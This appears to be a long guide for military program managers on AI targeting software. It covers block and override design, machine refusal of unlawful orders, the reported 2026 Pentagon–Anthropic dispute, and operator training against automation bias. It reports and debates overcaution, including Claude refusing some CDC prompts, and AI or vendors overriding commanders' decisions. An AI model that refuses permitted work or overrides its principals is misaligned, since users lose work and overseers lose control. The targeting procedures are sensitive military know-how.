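| A surveillance drone leaves its search area | The operator can bring it back | Soft block |
| A strike would hit a hospital on a recently checked list | Irreversible, and the block is rarely wrong | Hard block |
| A strike falls inside a zone drawn on an old map | Irreversible, but the block is often wrong | Two-person override |
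| A strike may cause excessive civilian harm | The law requires judgment | Soft block until the commander, with legal advice, has decided |
| An aircraft is about to hit the ground | One or two seconds remain | Automatic recovery with an instant pilot override |

If the enemy launches attacks from a hospital, the hospital can lose its legal protection, normally after a warning. A hard block on striking hospitals therefore needs a way for a senior commander and a lawyer to change a hospital's status, even if that takes an hour.

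### Limits that restrain force and limits that compel it

The rule for choosing a block is meant for software that restrains the use of force. Software limits can also push people to use force, and these need much stricter treatment because they take away the freedom to hold fire that rules of engagement often allow.

A weapon that fires if nobody answers plainly acts without human approval. A program can also undermine an officer's decision less obviously, by offering a rejected target to the next available unit. If an officer rejects a warehouse as a target because people keep arriving on foot, the next officer may see only a new recommendation to strike it. The software should keep the objection attached to the target and block approval of the strike until the approving officer has seen it.

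Holding fire should normally take one person and one action, with no explanation required beforehand. Arkin and colleagues allow this, but their screen also shows the operator which obligations they are neglecting. That could help someone who hasn't noticed that friendly soldiers are under attack. But if the message appears after every stop, it will probably feel like a reprimand. It would be better to state the fact, such as "friendly unit under fire 400 metres north", and leave out the word "obligation".

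Software can also penalise restraint through the records it keeps, for example by ranking officers by how quickly they approve strikes or by alerting a superior whenever someone declines one. When someone overrides a limit to permit force, the program should send that override to a lawyer at once, but it should keep decisions to hold fire in the ordinary log. The unit's procedures should determine whether commanders may use that log in discipline.

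A ship's defence against incoming missiles is an exception, since a commander may reasonably set it in advance to fire if nobody answers. Even then, one person should be able to stop it immediately.

### Should a machine refuse an unlawful order?

Arkin and colleagues ask whether an armed robot has a right, or even a responsibility, to refuse an unethical order, and answer with "an unequivocal yes". Unlike a soldier, a robot that refuses doesn't risk prison or a ruined career, and it doesn't need to shoot first to save itself. Software can also check every order against a no-strike list equally reliably at any hour.

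The argument for these limits is also political. A government that wants to turn its forces on its own population has usually needed many soldiers to cooperate, and some may refuse. If software does those soldiers' work, this protection disappears unless the software can also refuse such orders.

The main practical objection is that a machine working from an outdated record would fail to recognize an unlawful order, just as a pilot given only coordinates would. Mistaken refusals could also spread much faster among machines than among soldiers, because a single coding error could ground a thousand drones in the same hour. An enemy who learned the rules could exploit them, for example by parking launchers beside clinics.

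Officers might also start to assume that a strike is legal whenever the software doesn't refuse it. But the software may have checked only whether the building was on a list, not whether the expected harm was excessive.

The hardest problem is who controls the rule that the software enforces. A government that can change the rule can remove it before committing a crime. Putting the rule beyond the government's control would protect against tyranny, but it would also threaten legitimate command, because someone outside the chain of command could then veto lawful operations as well as unlawful ones.

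For most orders, software that raises a question is easier to justify than software that refuses. It can show that a building's record is six years old, request a recent image and send the case to a lawyer. Under the Australian rules described earlier, soldiers must similarly seek clarification of an ambiguous order. Refusal makes most sense for a short list of cases in which the law is clear and the software can check the facts, such as a strike on a hospital whose status somebody confirmed that morning. People would still have a duty to refuse any other order that is clearly unlawful.

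### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In 2026 the question of who may set limits reached the courts. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude model since 2024. The company's terms for the Pentagon allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

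In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". The company agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Hegseth gave it three days to accept. He said he would otherwise label it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and the formal supply chain risk designation followed in early March.

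Anthropic gave different reasons for its two limits. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, a claim that performance tests could help to settle. On surveillance, it argued that AI makes things possible that existing law "was not written to address", so a lawful use could still be dangerous. This is a disagreement about what the law should be, which tests cannot settle. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. He also offered to help the department move to another supplier.

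The Pentagon argued that the law and the chain of command already set the limits, and that a company's additional terms amounted to a veto over operations. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, warned that Anthropic might disable or alter the model during a war. He also said Anthropic told officials in December that they would have to call the company in real time to request an exception. In May the government's lawyer told judges there was a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

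The California court found that the disputed terms were purely contractual and that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them. The company could not see the Pentagon's prompts, and it could not alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had deployed it.

Training can still produce refusals that aren't written into any contract. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. Anthropic worked with the government and other companies to fix the problem. The cause seems to have been an unintended mismatch between a general product and a specialist user. A targeting staff could meet the same problem at a worse time.

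Both sides were partly right about override authority. If Michael's account is right, telephoning a company for permission would be a poor way to get an exception, because the call might take longer than the decision allows and the person answering would know little about the operation. But a developer knows things about its model's failures that a commander doesn't, much as an aircraft manufacturer knows the speed at which a wing may break. That knowledge is a good reason to give the developer's warnings great weight in testing, though a weaker reason to let the developer decide individual cases.

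### What the courts decided

Two federal courts reached different results under different laws. On 27 August the California court set aside one designation of Anthropic. It found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism, and that Anthropic didn't meet the definition of a supply chain risk in the law behind that designation, which concerns sabotage or subversion by an adversary.

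On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, voted two to one to uphold a separate designation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the opinions at length. The majority read a broader 2018 law as covering anyone who might manipulate a product to deny its function, even with "noble intentions". Anthropic had no remote "kill switch", but the judges noted that the company shapes Claude's behaviour by training each new version, and that the Pentagon can't use old versions forever. They also found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's views on regulation.

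Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought the law targeted subversive and deceptive acts and did not cover a contractor that openly enforced restrictions on its product. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would face the same choice between agreeing to the secretary's demands and being labelled a threat.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026) predicts in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court will probably agree, because it has reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018. Meanwhile, the Pentagon has been replacing Anthropic's product. Vincent (2026) reported in September in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads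 off Anthropic by October* that the move was nearly complete.

### Other companies' terms

Hegseth's January strategy requires "any lawful use" language in every Pentagon contract for AI services. At the February meeting he told Anthropic that other suppliers had never raised its concerns. OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the break with Anthropic. Amodei dismissed that deal's "safety layer" as "safety theater" in an internal memo that later leaked, but he is a weak source on the terms of a competitor's contract. The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands* reports that the Pentagon has since signed classified agreements with Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business.

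Press summaries are a poor guide to what these companies will allow. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) had to rely on records that Biddle's news outlet sued to obtain. A program manager should read the contract clauses, including those in agreements between the model's developer and the contractor that supplies the finished system. Anthropic's restrictions, for example, reached the Pentagon through such contractors.

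An "any lawful use" clause removes the supplier's contractual limits, but it doesn't remove refusals the model learned in training or create a no-strike list or a stop button. Because the supplier sets fewer limits, the program office has to write more of its own.

### The bar on vendors disabling fielded systems

The June presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, addresses the fear that a company might switch off its product during a war. Companies must get government approval before they disable, degrade or modify an AI system that the military depends on, The Next Web reports. A summary by Carahsoft, which resells technology to the government, says agencies must guarantee this protection "via contract or other means", against adversaries as well as vendors. Crowell & Moring add that agencies must end agreements with companies that show a "pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the administration's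 policy.

The clause protects a unit from losing a tool during a mission, but it could also delay an urgent repair. If a developer discovered that its model mistook ambulances for military lorries in heavy rain, it would need approval before changing the fielded version, and units might keep using the faulty one while officials considered the request.

A refusal already present when the government accepted the model would not seem to violate the clause, since nobody has modified the model. A new version with additional refusals would need approval, which gives the program office a chance to test it first, provided the contract requires the developer to disclose the change.

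Four contract terms would cover most of these problems:

- Before acceptance, the supplier lists every built-in limit and every type of refusal it knows about, and the government tests them with realistic requests.
- The supplier reports any later change to those limits, and nobody installs the new version until the government has approved it.
- A named official is on call at all hours to approve urgent safety repairs, with a deadline of perhaps one hour.
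- The commander of the unit can switch the system off without asking the supplier or the program office.

The last term is compatible with NSPM-11, whose prohibition applies to vendors. In the ambulance example, the term would let a commander stop using the model as soon as the warning arrived, while the official was still reading the repair request.

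## Training operators and commanders to judge AI advice

Operators can use a stop button well only if they can tell when the software is wrong. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Army crews twice shot down friendly aircraft that their Patriot air-defence system had mistaken for missiles. The Patriot followed programmed rules rather than learning from data, as newer AI does, but its crews, like operators of newer AI, had to notice when the system gave a wrong label with no sign of doubt.

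### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Late on 22 March 2003, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait. A Patriot battery's screen showed it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, coming straight at the battery. The crew sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, got no reply and fired, killing both airmen aboard the Tornado.

According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire and followed their rules of engagement. The US Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. They had practised recognising generic threats, but not false alarms or the specific threats in Iraq. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

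Training was only one of several causes. The Tornado's identification equipment had a fault that its crew didn't know about. The software's definition of an anti-radiation missile was so broad that a descending aircraft could fit it. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the battery crew had a poor picture of the surrounding airspace.

Commanders then had units leave the Patriot in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until somebody made a launcher ready. Soon afterwards, radar interference created a false ballistic missile on the screen. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," meaning only that the batteries should prepare. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. With no ballistic missile there, the interceptor homed in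 on a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot.

John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who studied both incidents for the Army, writes in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that the officer either didn't know the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot. An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer, but Hawley thought a reprimand was unwarranted because the crews had done what the Army taught them to do.

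The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, judged the Patriot a substantial success against the nine ballistic missiles it engaged. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the same period, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile. Automatic operation and crews who trusted the system suited a heavy missile attack, but most of what the Patriots detected was friendly. The board called for more operator control, with changes to software, displays and training. Its full report is classified, but in a released extract the board recommended practice on "confusing and complex scenarios that contain unbriefed surprises".

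According to an Army briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot officers had also trained mainly on ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to track aircraft had "atrophied".

Hawley's main conclusion is that automation often increases the expertise people need, because they have to understand the software as well as the battle. With a poorly trained crew, he writes, a supervised system becomes "a de facto fully automated system". The Army's investigators criticised its reliance on "rote drills". In *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems* (2006), Hawley, Mares and Giammanco estimated that a new American Patriot officer could qualify in about eight months. An Israeli officer needed at least 31 months, and an American air traffic controller 28 to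 40. They did not claim that either of the longer programmes was the right length.

The Army later added incidents like those of 2003 to its courses and taught crews to question the software's labels, but it did not lengthen the training much. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) describes a unit that completed its scheduled training for a test of new Patriot software without meeting its performance objectives. During the test, the unit repeated many of the old mistakes. Ten years later, Hawley reported that such mistakes still occurred in tests, especially when events didn't go as planned. He also doubts that any training can keep people alert through hours in which almost nothing goes wrong, so a program manager shouldn't use a course to excuse a design that depends on constant vigilance.

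### Teaching how this system fails

A course should begin with the system the staff will use. Drawing on earlier research, Hawley and colleagues recommend teaching operators how reliable the system is, why it fails and which conditions make failure more likely, so that their trust in it varies with the situation. For the targeting software in the earlier examples, an officer would learn that its labels are much less reliable for buildings near homes than for buildings on isolated bases. The officer should also know where the supplier tested the software and how old its building records are.

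The program office can summarize this information on one page, using its test results. Suppliers may resist putting their product's failures on a card beside every screen, so the contract should require the card.

A general introduction to AI is a poor substitute and might even do harm. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) gave 9,000 adults in nine countries a target identification task. Participants made a first judgment, received advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. People who knew least about AI tended slightly to reject its advice. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to over-rely on it, and over-reliance levelled off among those who knew most.

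The sample came from the United States, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden, Britain, China and Russia, with only urban adults in the last two (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, *What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026). Horowitz and Kahn compared people who already differed in knowledge and did not train anyone, so the curve doesn't prove that a short course causes overconfidence. Military evidence remains limited. A 2025 experiment found West Point cadets better calibrated than similar civilians, but could not establish that their training was the reason.

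Enthusiasm for AI may also make people less careful. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions if they viewed AI favourably or if making a correction took extra effort. This supports making AI advice as easy to reject as to approve. It is also a reason not to have the supplier's sales staff teach the course, since they may encourage trainees to view AI favourably.

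### Practising with seeded errors

Warning people that software can fail is much less effective than letting them see it fail. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008) tested this in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* with 24 engineering students, one of whom they later excluded. The students supervised a simulated spacecraft's life-support system while software raised alarms, diagnosed faults and recommended repairs. The researchers warned all the students that the software could fail. In training, half the students also experienced two faults for which it raised no alarm.

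All the students then worked with the software for 100 minutes. It handled the first nine faults correctly, failed to report two of the next four, and gave a wrong diagnosis for the last.

| Error in the later session | Warning only | Warning and practice with missed alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Missed the first fault without an alarm | 80% | 18% |
| Missed the second fault without an alarm | 22% | 18% |
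| Followed the wrong diagnosis | About three-quarters | About three-quarters |

Practice helped students greatly with the first missed alarm. Those who hadn't practiced caught up by the second, presumably because the first had taught them the same lesson. In combat, people could die if operators first learn that lesson from a real missed alarm.

Practice with missed alarms did not protect people from the wrong diagnosis, an error they had not practised. In an earlier experiment from the same laboratory, students who had practised with wrong diagnoses checked later diagnoses more carefully, but did not watch the system more closely when no alarm was showing. The groups were small, but the two results are consistent. They suggest that teaching targeting staff to spot mislabelled buildings may not help them notice a clinic that the software never flagged.

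*Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010) tested how long the benefit lasts in a larger experiment, using a similar simulation with 88 students. All of them had first passed a test of finding faults without the software. Half saw the software give a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. It then gave either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses before a final wrong one. Only 4.5% of those who had seen the early failure followed the final diagnosis, compared with 20.4% of the rest. The number of correct diagnoses made no significant difference.

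The longest session lasted about two hours, so the experiment doesn't show whether the benefit would last through a week of leave or a deployment. Students who had seen an early failure checked more of the relevant information (97.4% versus 92.0%) without taking significantly longer.

Of the 11 people who followed the final wrong diagnosis, five had opened all the information they needed to see that it was wrong. Most of these five seem to have looked at it without taking it in. Instructors should therefore ask officers what an image showed, as well as whether they opened it.

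*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review that Manzey co-wrote, reaches the more pessimistic conclusion that automation bias affects experts as well as beginners and "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". His experiments are compatible with this if "prevented" means eliminated. Practice reduced some errors, but about one in six people still missed the first fault without an alarm.

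Hawley and colleagues warn that once an unusual event enters a training programme, repetition makes it routine. If every course includes the same school with an outdated record, students will learn to look for that school. Instructors therefore need a large stock of cases and should regularly add new types of error. *Enhancing Fire Control Decision-Making with the Patriot Cognitive Skills Trainer* describes an existing desktop module that gives less experienced air defenders practice with complex situations.

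### Why too many seeded errors teach distrust

If instructors make half of all practice recommendations wrong to give students more errors to find, students may also learn to expect errors that often.

Suppose that 10% of a system's real recommendations are wrong. People arriving on foot at a supposed warehouse are a warning sign that appears with 80% of wrong recommendations and 10% of sound ones. The same sign means something quite different in a drill where half the recommendations are wrong:

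| Per 1,000 recommendations | Real use, 10% wrong | Drill, 50% wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong, with the warning sign | 80 | 400 |
| Sound, with the warning sign | 90 | 50 |
| Chance that a recommendation with the sign is wrong | 47% | 89% |

An officer who rejects every recommendation with the sign will do very well in the drill. In real use, that officer would reject 90 sound recommendations to stop 80 wrong ones. When there is time, the officer should usually ask for another look instead.

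Distrust also fades slowly. In the experiment by Reichenbach and colleagues, trust fell sharply after one early failure and had not fully recovered after 15 correct diagnoses. Some of that caution was useful, since the students who experienced the early failure caught more errors. But repeated failures could cause algorithm aversion.

Hawley and colleagues cite research suggesting that an automated aid that is right less than 75% of the time is worse than having no aid. If more than a quarter of the recommendations in a realistic exercise are wrong, students may be practising with a tool they should switch off.

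A realistic error rate has a drawback too, because an officer who reviews 20 recommendations will see only about two errors. It is probably best to use two types of exercise. In short drills, half the recommendations can be wrong, provided the instructor tells students so and gives them the real rate. Longer exercises should use the real rate, and students shouldn't know which recommendations are wrong. In both, the instructor should discuss sound recommendations that students rejected as well as errors they missed.

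Seeded errors belong on a training copy of the system, with no connection to live operations. Otherwise somebody may eventually act on one.

### Practice without the AI

An officer who can't judge a target without the software has little basis for disagreeing with it. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI advice in pathology, cites a theory that people with little experience of a task are more likely to rely too much on automation. It also cites research finding that people tend to follow a system when they trust it more than themselves.

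Using AI can hide a lack of skill. *The Psychology of Learning from Machines* (2026) describes a Wharton business school study in which students who practised with generative AI did better during practice. When they lost access to it for an exam, they scored 17% worse than students who had never used it. School exams have little in common with targeting, but trainers still cannot assume that a staff that does well with the software could manage without it.

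New officers should therefore learn to read images, compare sources and estimate civilian harm before they use software that recommends answers. Hawley and colleagues left open whether people must first learn on a less automated system, but they thought automation itself might hinder the development of expertise. Experienced officers also need unaided practice. A unit could run one exercise in ten without recommendations and compare its accuracy with earlier results. One in ten is a guess, and a unit should practise unaided more often if its accuracy falls.

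Practicing without the software takes time from other training, and the results may look poor compared with the software's. But it prepares the unit to keep working if jamming or a cyberattack disables the system, or if a commander decides to switch it off.

### Deciding under time pressure

Time pressure doesn't always increase automation bias. *Stuck on Suggestions* found that earlier studies had mixed results, perhaps because the effect depends on the task. Trainers therefore have to test their own staff at the pace they expect in war.

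Accounts differ on how long the Patriot crew that hit the Tornado had to decide. The Ministry of Defence says about one minute, while Hawley says less than ten seconds. The ministry's figure is probably more accurate because it comes from a formal inquiry with access to the aircraft's data recorder and to British and American witness statements. If it is right, the crew had time to wait, but their training discouraged waiting.

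A drill can teach people to use the time they have. Suppose a missile will arrive in 60 seconds and the crew must fire at least 20 seconds before that. They have 40 seconds to watch for a change of course or get a reply to an identification query. If the instructor rewards the fastest shot, the crew will learn to fire without using most of that time. The score should depend on whether the decision is right, with no bonus for making it early.

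Waiting would be dangerous if many missiles arrived together, because the crew might run out of time to fire at them all. Crews should practise both situations and learn to recognise which one they are in. They should also rehearse the default the commander has chosen for when time runs out.

### Refusing and holding fire

Practice at spotting errors doesn't prepare an officer to tell a colonel "no". The best field evidence on training soldiers to act ethically is *Effectiveness of Battlefield-Ethics Training during Combat Deployment* (Warner et al., *The Lancet*, 2011). It describes a programme in which leaders in an American brigade used film clips to discuss with their own soldiers the treatment of civilians, about halfway through a 15-month deployment in Iraq.

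The researchers surveyed 397 randomly selected soldiers before the training and 421 about three months after it. The share who reported unnecessarily damaging private property fell from 13.6% to 5.0%. The share willing to report a member of their unit for mistreating a civilian rose from 36% to 59%.

The results are encouraging, but the study had no comparison brigade, so changes in the fighting might explain part of the improvement. Soldiers also reported their own behaviour, and the training may have taught some of them what to write. The programme covered face-to-face treatment of civilians, and the study did not test whether anyone would refuse a strike that software recommended.

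Leader-led discussion is still a sensible starting point. For AI advice, it could use four cases:

- The software recommends an attack on a building that is plainly a working clinic, and the officer must refuse.
- A building's use is unclear, so the officer must ask for a recent image and legal advice.
- A strike is lawful, but a crowd will leave the street within ten minutes, and the officer may choose to wait.
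- A strike looks wrong at first, but good evidence shows that it is lawful and urgent.

The last case matters because a course in which every answer is "refuse" would teach people to stop thinking, just as rote drills do. Students should also practise saying things like "I can't confirm what this building is, and I'm requesting a new image," because such sentences are easier to say under pressure if they have said them before. The commander should attend, since a junior officer will want to know how the commander reacts.

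### Training commanders separately

Commanders may never use the software themselves, but they decide how fast the staff works and how confident the software must be before it reports a target. Directive 3000.09 only requires the services to certify operators, so a program manager should write commander training into the fielding plan. The F/A-18 case shows why commanders need it, because the officer at headquarters gave an order that sounded cautious without realising what the software would do with it.

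*Preparing USAF Operational Planners For The Ethical Fielding Of Tactical AI Technologies* (Hurley, 2026) proposes how planners and operators should divide decisions about armed aircraft with AI. Planners would keep decisions whose effects reach beyond a single fight, such as how much risk to accept or whether an aircraft may depart from its planned strike time. Pilots and other operators would keep purely tactical choices. Planners might let an AI aircraft contribute sensor data but allow only a human to declare another aircraft hostile or clear the AI aircraft to fire. Hurley, a fighter pilot, argues from operational experience and research on trust, and does not test the proposal. But the proposal gives trainers a useful list of decisions to rehearse with commanders.

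One good exercise shows how the confidence setting affects workload. Suppose there are 100 enemy launchers in an area, each report takes five minutes to review, and the staff has 12 hours of review time:

| | Sensitive setting | Strict setting |
|---|---|---|
| Real launchers reported | 95 | 80 |
| Lorries reported as launchers | 205 | 20 |
| Time to review every report | 25 hours | 8 hours 20 minutes |
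| Launchers among the reports reviewed in 12 hours | About 46 | 80 |

The sensitive setting flags more launchers, but the staff doesn't have time to review all its reports. In 12 hours, they could review only 144 of the 300, which would include about 46 launchers if the reports came in random order. With the strict setting, they could review all 80 of the launchers it flagged. A commander with twice as many staff might reasonably choose the sensitive setting.

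In another exercise, the instructor would describe the system's current mode, read out an order and ask the commander what the software will do. "Bring your launchers to ready" would be a good first order to use. The instructor should use the exact modes and wording of the unit's own system, because the officer in 2003 would not have learned from a general lecture on automation that a launcher was about to fire.

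### A two-day course for a brigade staff

The following course is for 12 operators and four senior staff, including the commander and a lawyer. It assumes that everyone already knows how to assess targets and that earlier tests found 10% of the software's recommendations wrong. Most cases are five-minute rechecks of targets that have already had a full review. The times and standards are starting points, because no study has tested this course.

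| Time | Operators | Commander and senior staff |
|---|---|---|
| **Day 1**, 08:00–09:00 | Judge 12 targets without AI | Take the same test |
| 09:00–10:00 | Learn how this version works, where it was tested and how it fails | Attend with the operators |
| 10:00–12:00 | Drill with 24 cases, of which 12 are wrong, and feedback after each | Join for the first hour, then do the confidence-setting exercise |
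| 13:00–15:00 | Review 20 cases at the planned pace, with two wrong, then discuss them | Plan staffing for 1,000 targets a day |
| 15:00–16:00 | Practise decisions with 60 seconds or less | Predict what the software will do after different orders |
| 16:00–17:00 | Discuss missed errors and sound advice they rejected | Join the discussion |
| **Day 2**, 08:00–09:00 | Build a short target list with the software off | Choose targets from that list |
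| 09:00–11:00 | Discuss refusal and holding fire | Lead the discussion with the lawyer |
| 11:00–12:00 | Practise the errors they missed on day 1 | Respond to a demand to double the pace |
| 13:00–16:20 | Take the final test of 40 cases, of which four are wrong | Take the commanders' test, then watch the operators |
| 16:20–17:00 | Review the results | Decide who can work alone and who needs more practice |

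The drill on the first morning includes three examples of each of four kinds of error: an outdated building record, a lorry mistaken for a launcher, coordinates for the building next door, and a protected site that the software failed to flag. The final test gives each operator three errors of these kinds and one of a new kind, such as a summary that contradicts its source. The new kind should change with every course.

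To catch an error, an operator must reject the recommendation or request another look, and must also name the problem. The pass standard has four parts:

- Together, the 12 operators catch at least 33 of the 36 errors of familiar kinds and at least 8 of the 12 of the new kind.
- Each operator catches at least three of their four errors.
- Each operator rejects no more than four of the 36 sound recommendations and postpones no more than eight.
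- The commander chooses a confidence setting that the staff can handle, states the fastest pace at which it can review every target, and correctly predicts the effect of five orders.

The limits on rejecting and postponing keep anyone from passing by distrusting every recommendation. The group standard is needed because four errors are too few to judge one person. An operator who notices only half of all errors would still catch at least three of the four about 31% of the time. A low group score on the new errors would suggest that the staff has memorised faults without learning how to check a recommendation.

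Two days of training can't replace the months or years it takes to become good at the underlying job. They also take 256 hours of staff time, which a brigade preparing to deploy may be reluctant to give. A smaller unit could spread the sessions over several weeks, which might help people remember what they learned.

The unit could start by repeating a 20-case exercise every three months, and shorten the interval if scores fall sooner. It should also run an exercise whenever the software changes, since a new model may have different weaknesses. Before the staff uses the new version, the program office should issue a new page of known failures and replace any practice cases that no longer match its behavior.

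## Procedures and command pressure that decide whether people override

An officer who caught every planted error in training may still approve nearly everything back at the unit. Suppose the software labels a building a warehouse, but the officer sees people arriving on foot and thinks it is probably a clinic. The commander wants 200 approvals by midnight, the unit has half the reviewers it needs, and a standing order tells staff to accept the software's labels unless they can prove them wrong. The officer approves the strike despite doubting the label.

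The officer approved the label without trusting it, so automation bias doesn't explain the approval. A better screen or another course would change little, because the officer already had the right answer. Only the command can drop the quota, add reviewers or rewrite the order. Someone outside the chain of command can find out which problem a unit has by privately asking officers what they believed when they approved a wrong recommendation. The screen or the training needs work if they believed the label, but if they doubted it, the cause is probably the command's quota, staffing or orders.

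### How blame favours approval

Fear of blame can also lead officers to approve the software's recommendations, even without a quota or an order. An officer who approves a wrong strike can point out that the software recommended it, but has no such excuse for rejecting a sound one, especially if the launcher it would have destroyed is later used to kill someone.

Suppose officers can put a number on the blame they expect for each mistake, and choose whatever exposes them to less of it:

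| Blame for approving a wrong strike | Blame for rejecting a sound one | The officer rejects only if the chance of error is above |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 83% |
| 5 | 5 | 50% |
| 10 | 2 | 17% |

In the first row, an officer who thinks a recommendation is 80% likely to be wrong still approves it. The last row also has a drawback, because a command that punishes only wrong strikes will forgo many sound ones. The numbers are invented, and nobody knows how strongly blame affects real targeting staff. A program manager can still reduce the problem by making "postpone" an option that carries no blame.

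Blame also tends to fall on junior people. Filler, in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, warns that senior leaders may push accountability down the ranks by pleading a lack of knowledge or control. He contrasts this with the US Navy, which removes a captain whose ship collides with another even if she was asleep, because she is responsible for building a crew that can act properly without her. By that standard, a commander who sets a quota should answer for the careless approvals that follow.

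### Israel's Lavender system

+972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024) gives an unusually detailed account of command pressure on people using a decision support system. The journalist Yuval Abraham interviewed six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers about Lavender, software that the military reportedly used in Gaza after the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023. They said that it rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant, and that at its peak it marked about 37,000 people as potential targets.

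In the interview *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), the computer scientist Rainer Rehak describes the method as positive-unlabeled learning. The software starts with a few confirmed militants and scores everyone else by statistical similarity to them. Somebody then chooses a threshold, and people who score above it become targets.

According to Abraham's sources, staff checked a random sample of several hundred selections about two weeks into the war and judged 90% of them correct. The army then approved general use of the lists. If Lavender marked a man as a militant, staff were to treat that as an order and no longer had to examine the intelligence behind it. To confirm the identity of a suspected junior militant, they only had to check that the target was male, since the armed groups have no women in their ranks. A senior officer called B. said he spent about 20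 seconds on each target and had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

The instruction about what to check probably mattered more than the 20 seconds, which attracted the most attention. B. said he did dozens of these checks a day. At 20 seconds each, 60 checks would take only 20 minutes, so he could perhaps have spent longer on each if the procedure had required it, though he may have had other work. But more time on the same check wouldn't have helped much. B. said a common error arose when a militant gave his phone to a son or brother, and listening longer to a man's voice would not reveal that.

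B. also described superiors shouting, "Bring us more targets." On days when too few people scored above the threshold, he said, the military attacked people with lower scores. The 90% figure was unreliable on those days because staff had measured it at the original threshold. Suppose 10,000 people score above the original threshold, 10% of them wrongly marked, and a lower threshold adds 5,000 people, 40% of them wrongly marked. The list then has 3,000 errors among 15,000 people, or 20%, while officers who remember the original check still expect 10%.

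Some sources defended the practice. B. trusted a statistical method more than "a soldier who lost a friend two days ago". Another officer thought verifying junior militants was a poor use of time in war. Grief can distort judgment, which is a reason to have other people do the checking or to add a second reviewer, but the sources described an army that had largely stopped checking.

### What the Israeli military disputes

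The Israeli military rejects this account. In its 2024 response to The Guardian, the IDF (Israel Defense Forces) said the "system" was simply a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people approved for attack. It denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It said that its directives require analysts to examine each target independently, and that commanders assess the expected civilian harm for each strike.

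+972 Magazine also obtained footage of a 2023 lecture by the head of a military intelligence AI centre. He described software that finds "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants, and said, "We rank the results and determine the threshold." The lecture is hard to reconcile with a denial that any such software exists. But he also said that people make the final decisions. The operation he described took place in 2021, so the footage doesn't show how officers worked in late 2023.

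The argument resumed in September 2026 with the documentary *'NAZA'*, named after the Hebrew acronym for collateral damage. Abraham and Szor (2026) write that they interviewed 24 soldiers and focused on orders and policies rather than departures from them. They conclude that the mass killing of civilians was intentional. The IDF "categorically rejects" the allegations and says nobody can verify who the witnesses are or whether they served. Ben Kimon (2026), in *Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at 'NAZA' film*, reports that the military also denied that it let AI select targets or approved strikes that risked 500 civilian deaths.

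*The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, points out that outsiders can't settle this without access to the systems. The two accounts may also conflict less than they seem to, because a directive can require independent examination while officers under pressure do almost none. The Cove concludes that Israel's procedures were either inadequate for the pace or too poorly documented to survive an independent review, and a program manager should want to avoid both problems.

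### The thresholds that commanders set

Later reporting focused more on decisions that a reviewer at a screen could not change. Reuters' *Israeli military loosened rules of engagement at start of Gaza war* reports that a New York Times investigation found the military let mid-ranking officers strike a wide range of targets where up to 20 civilians risked being killed. JTA's *IDF loosened rules of engagement after Oct. 7* adds that the Times reporters, who interviewed more than 100 people, found that the military relied on less intelligence to strike targets than in earlier conflicts.

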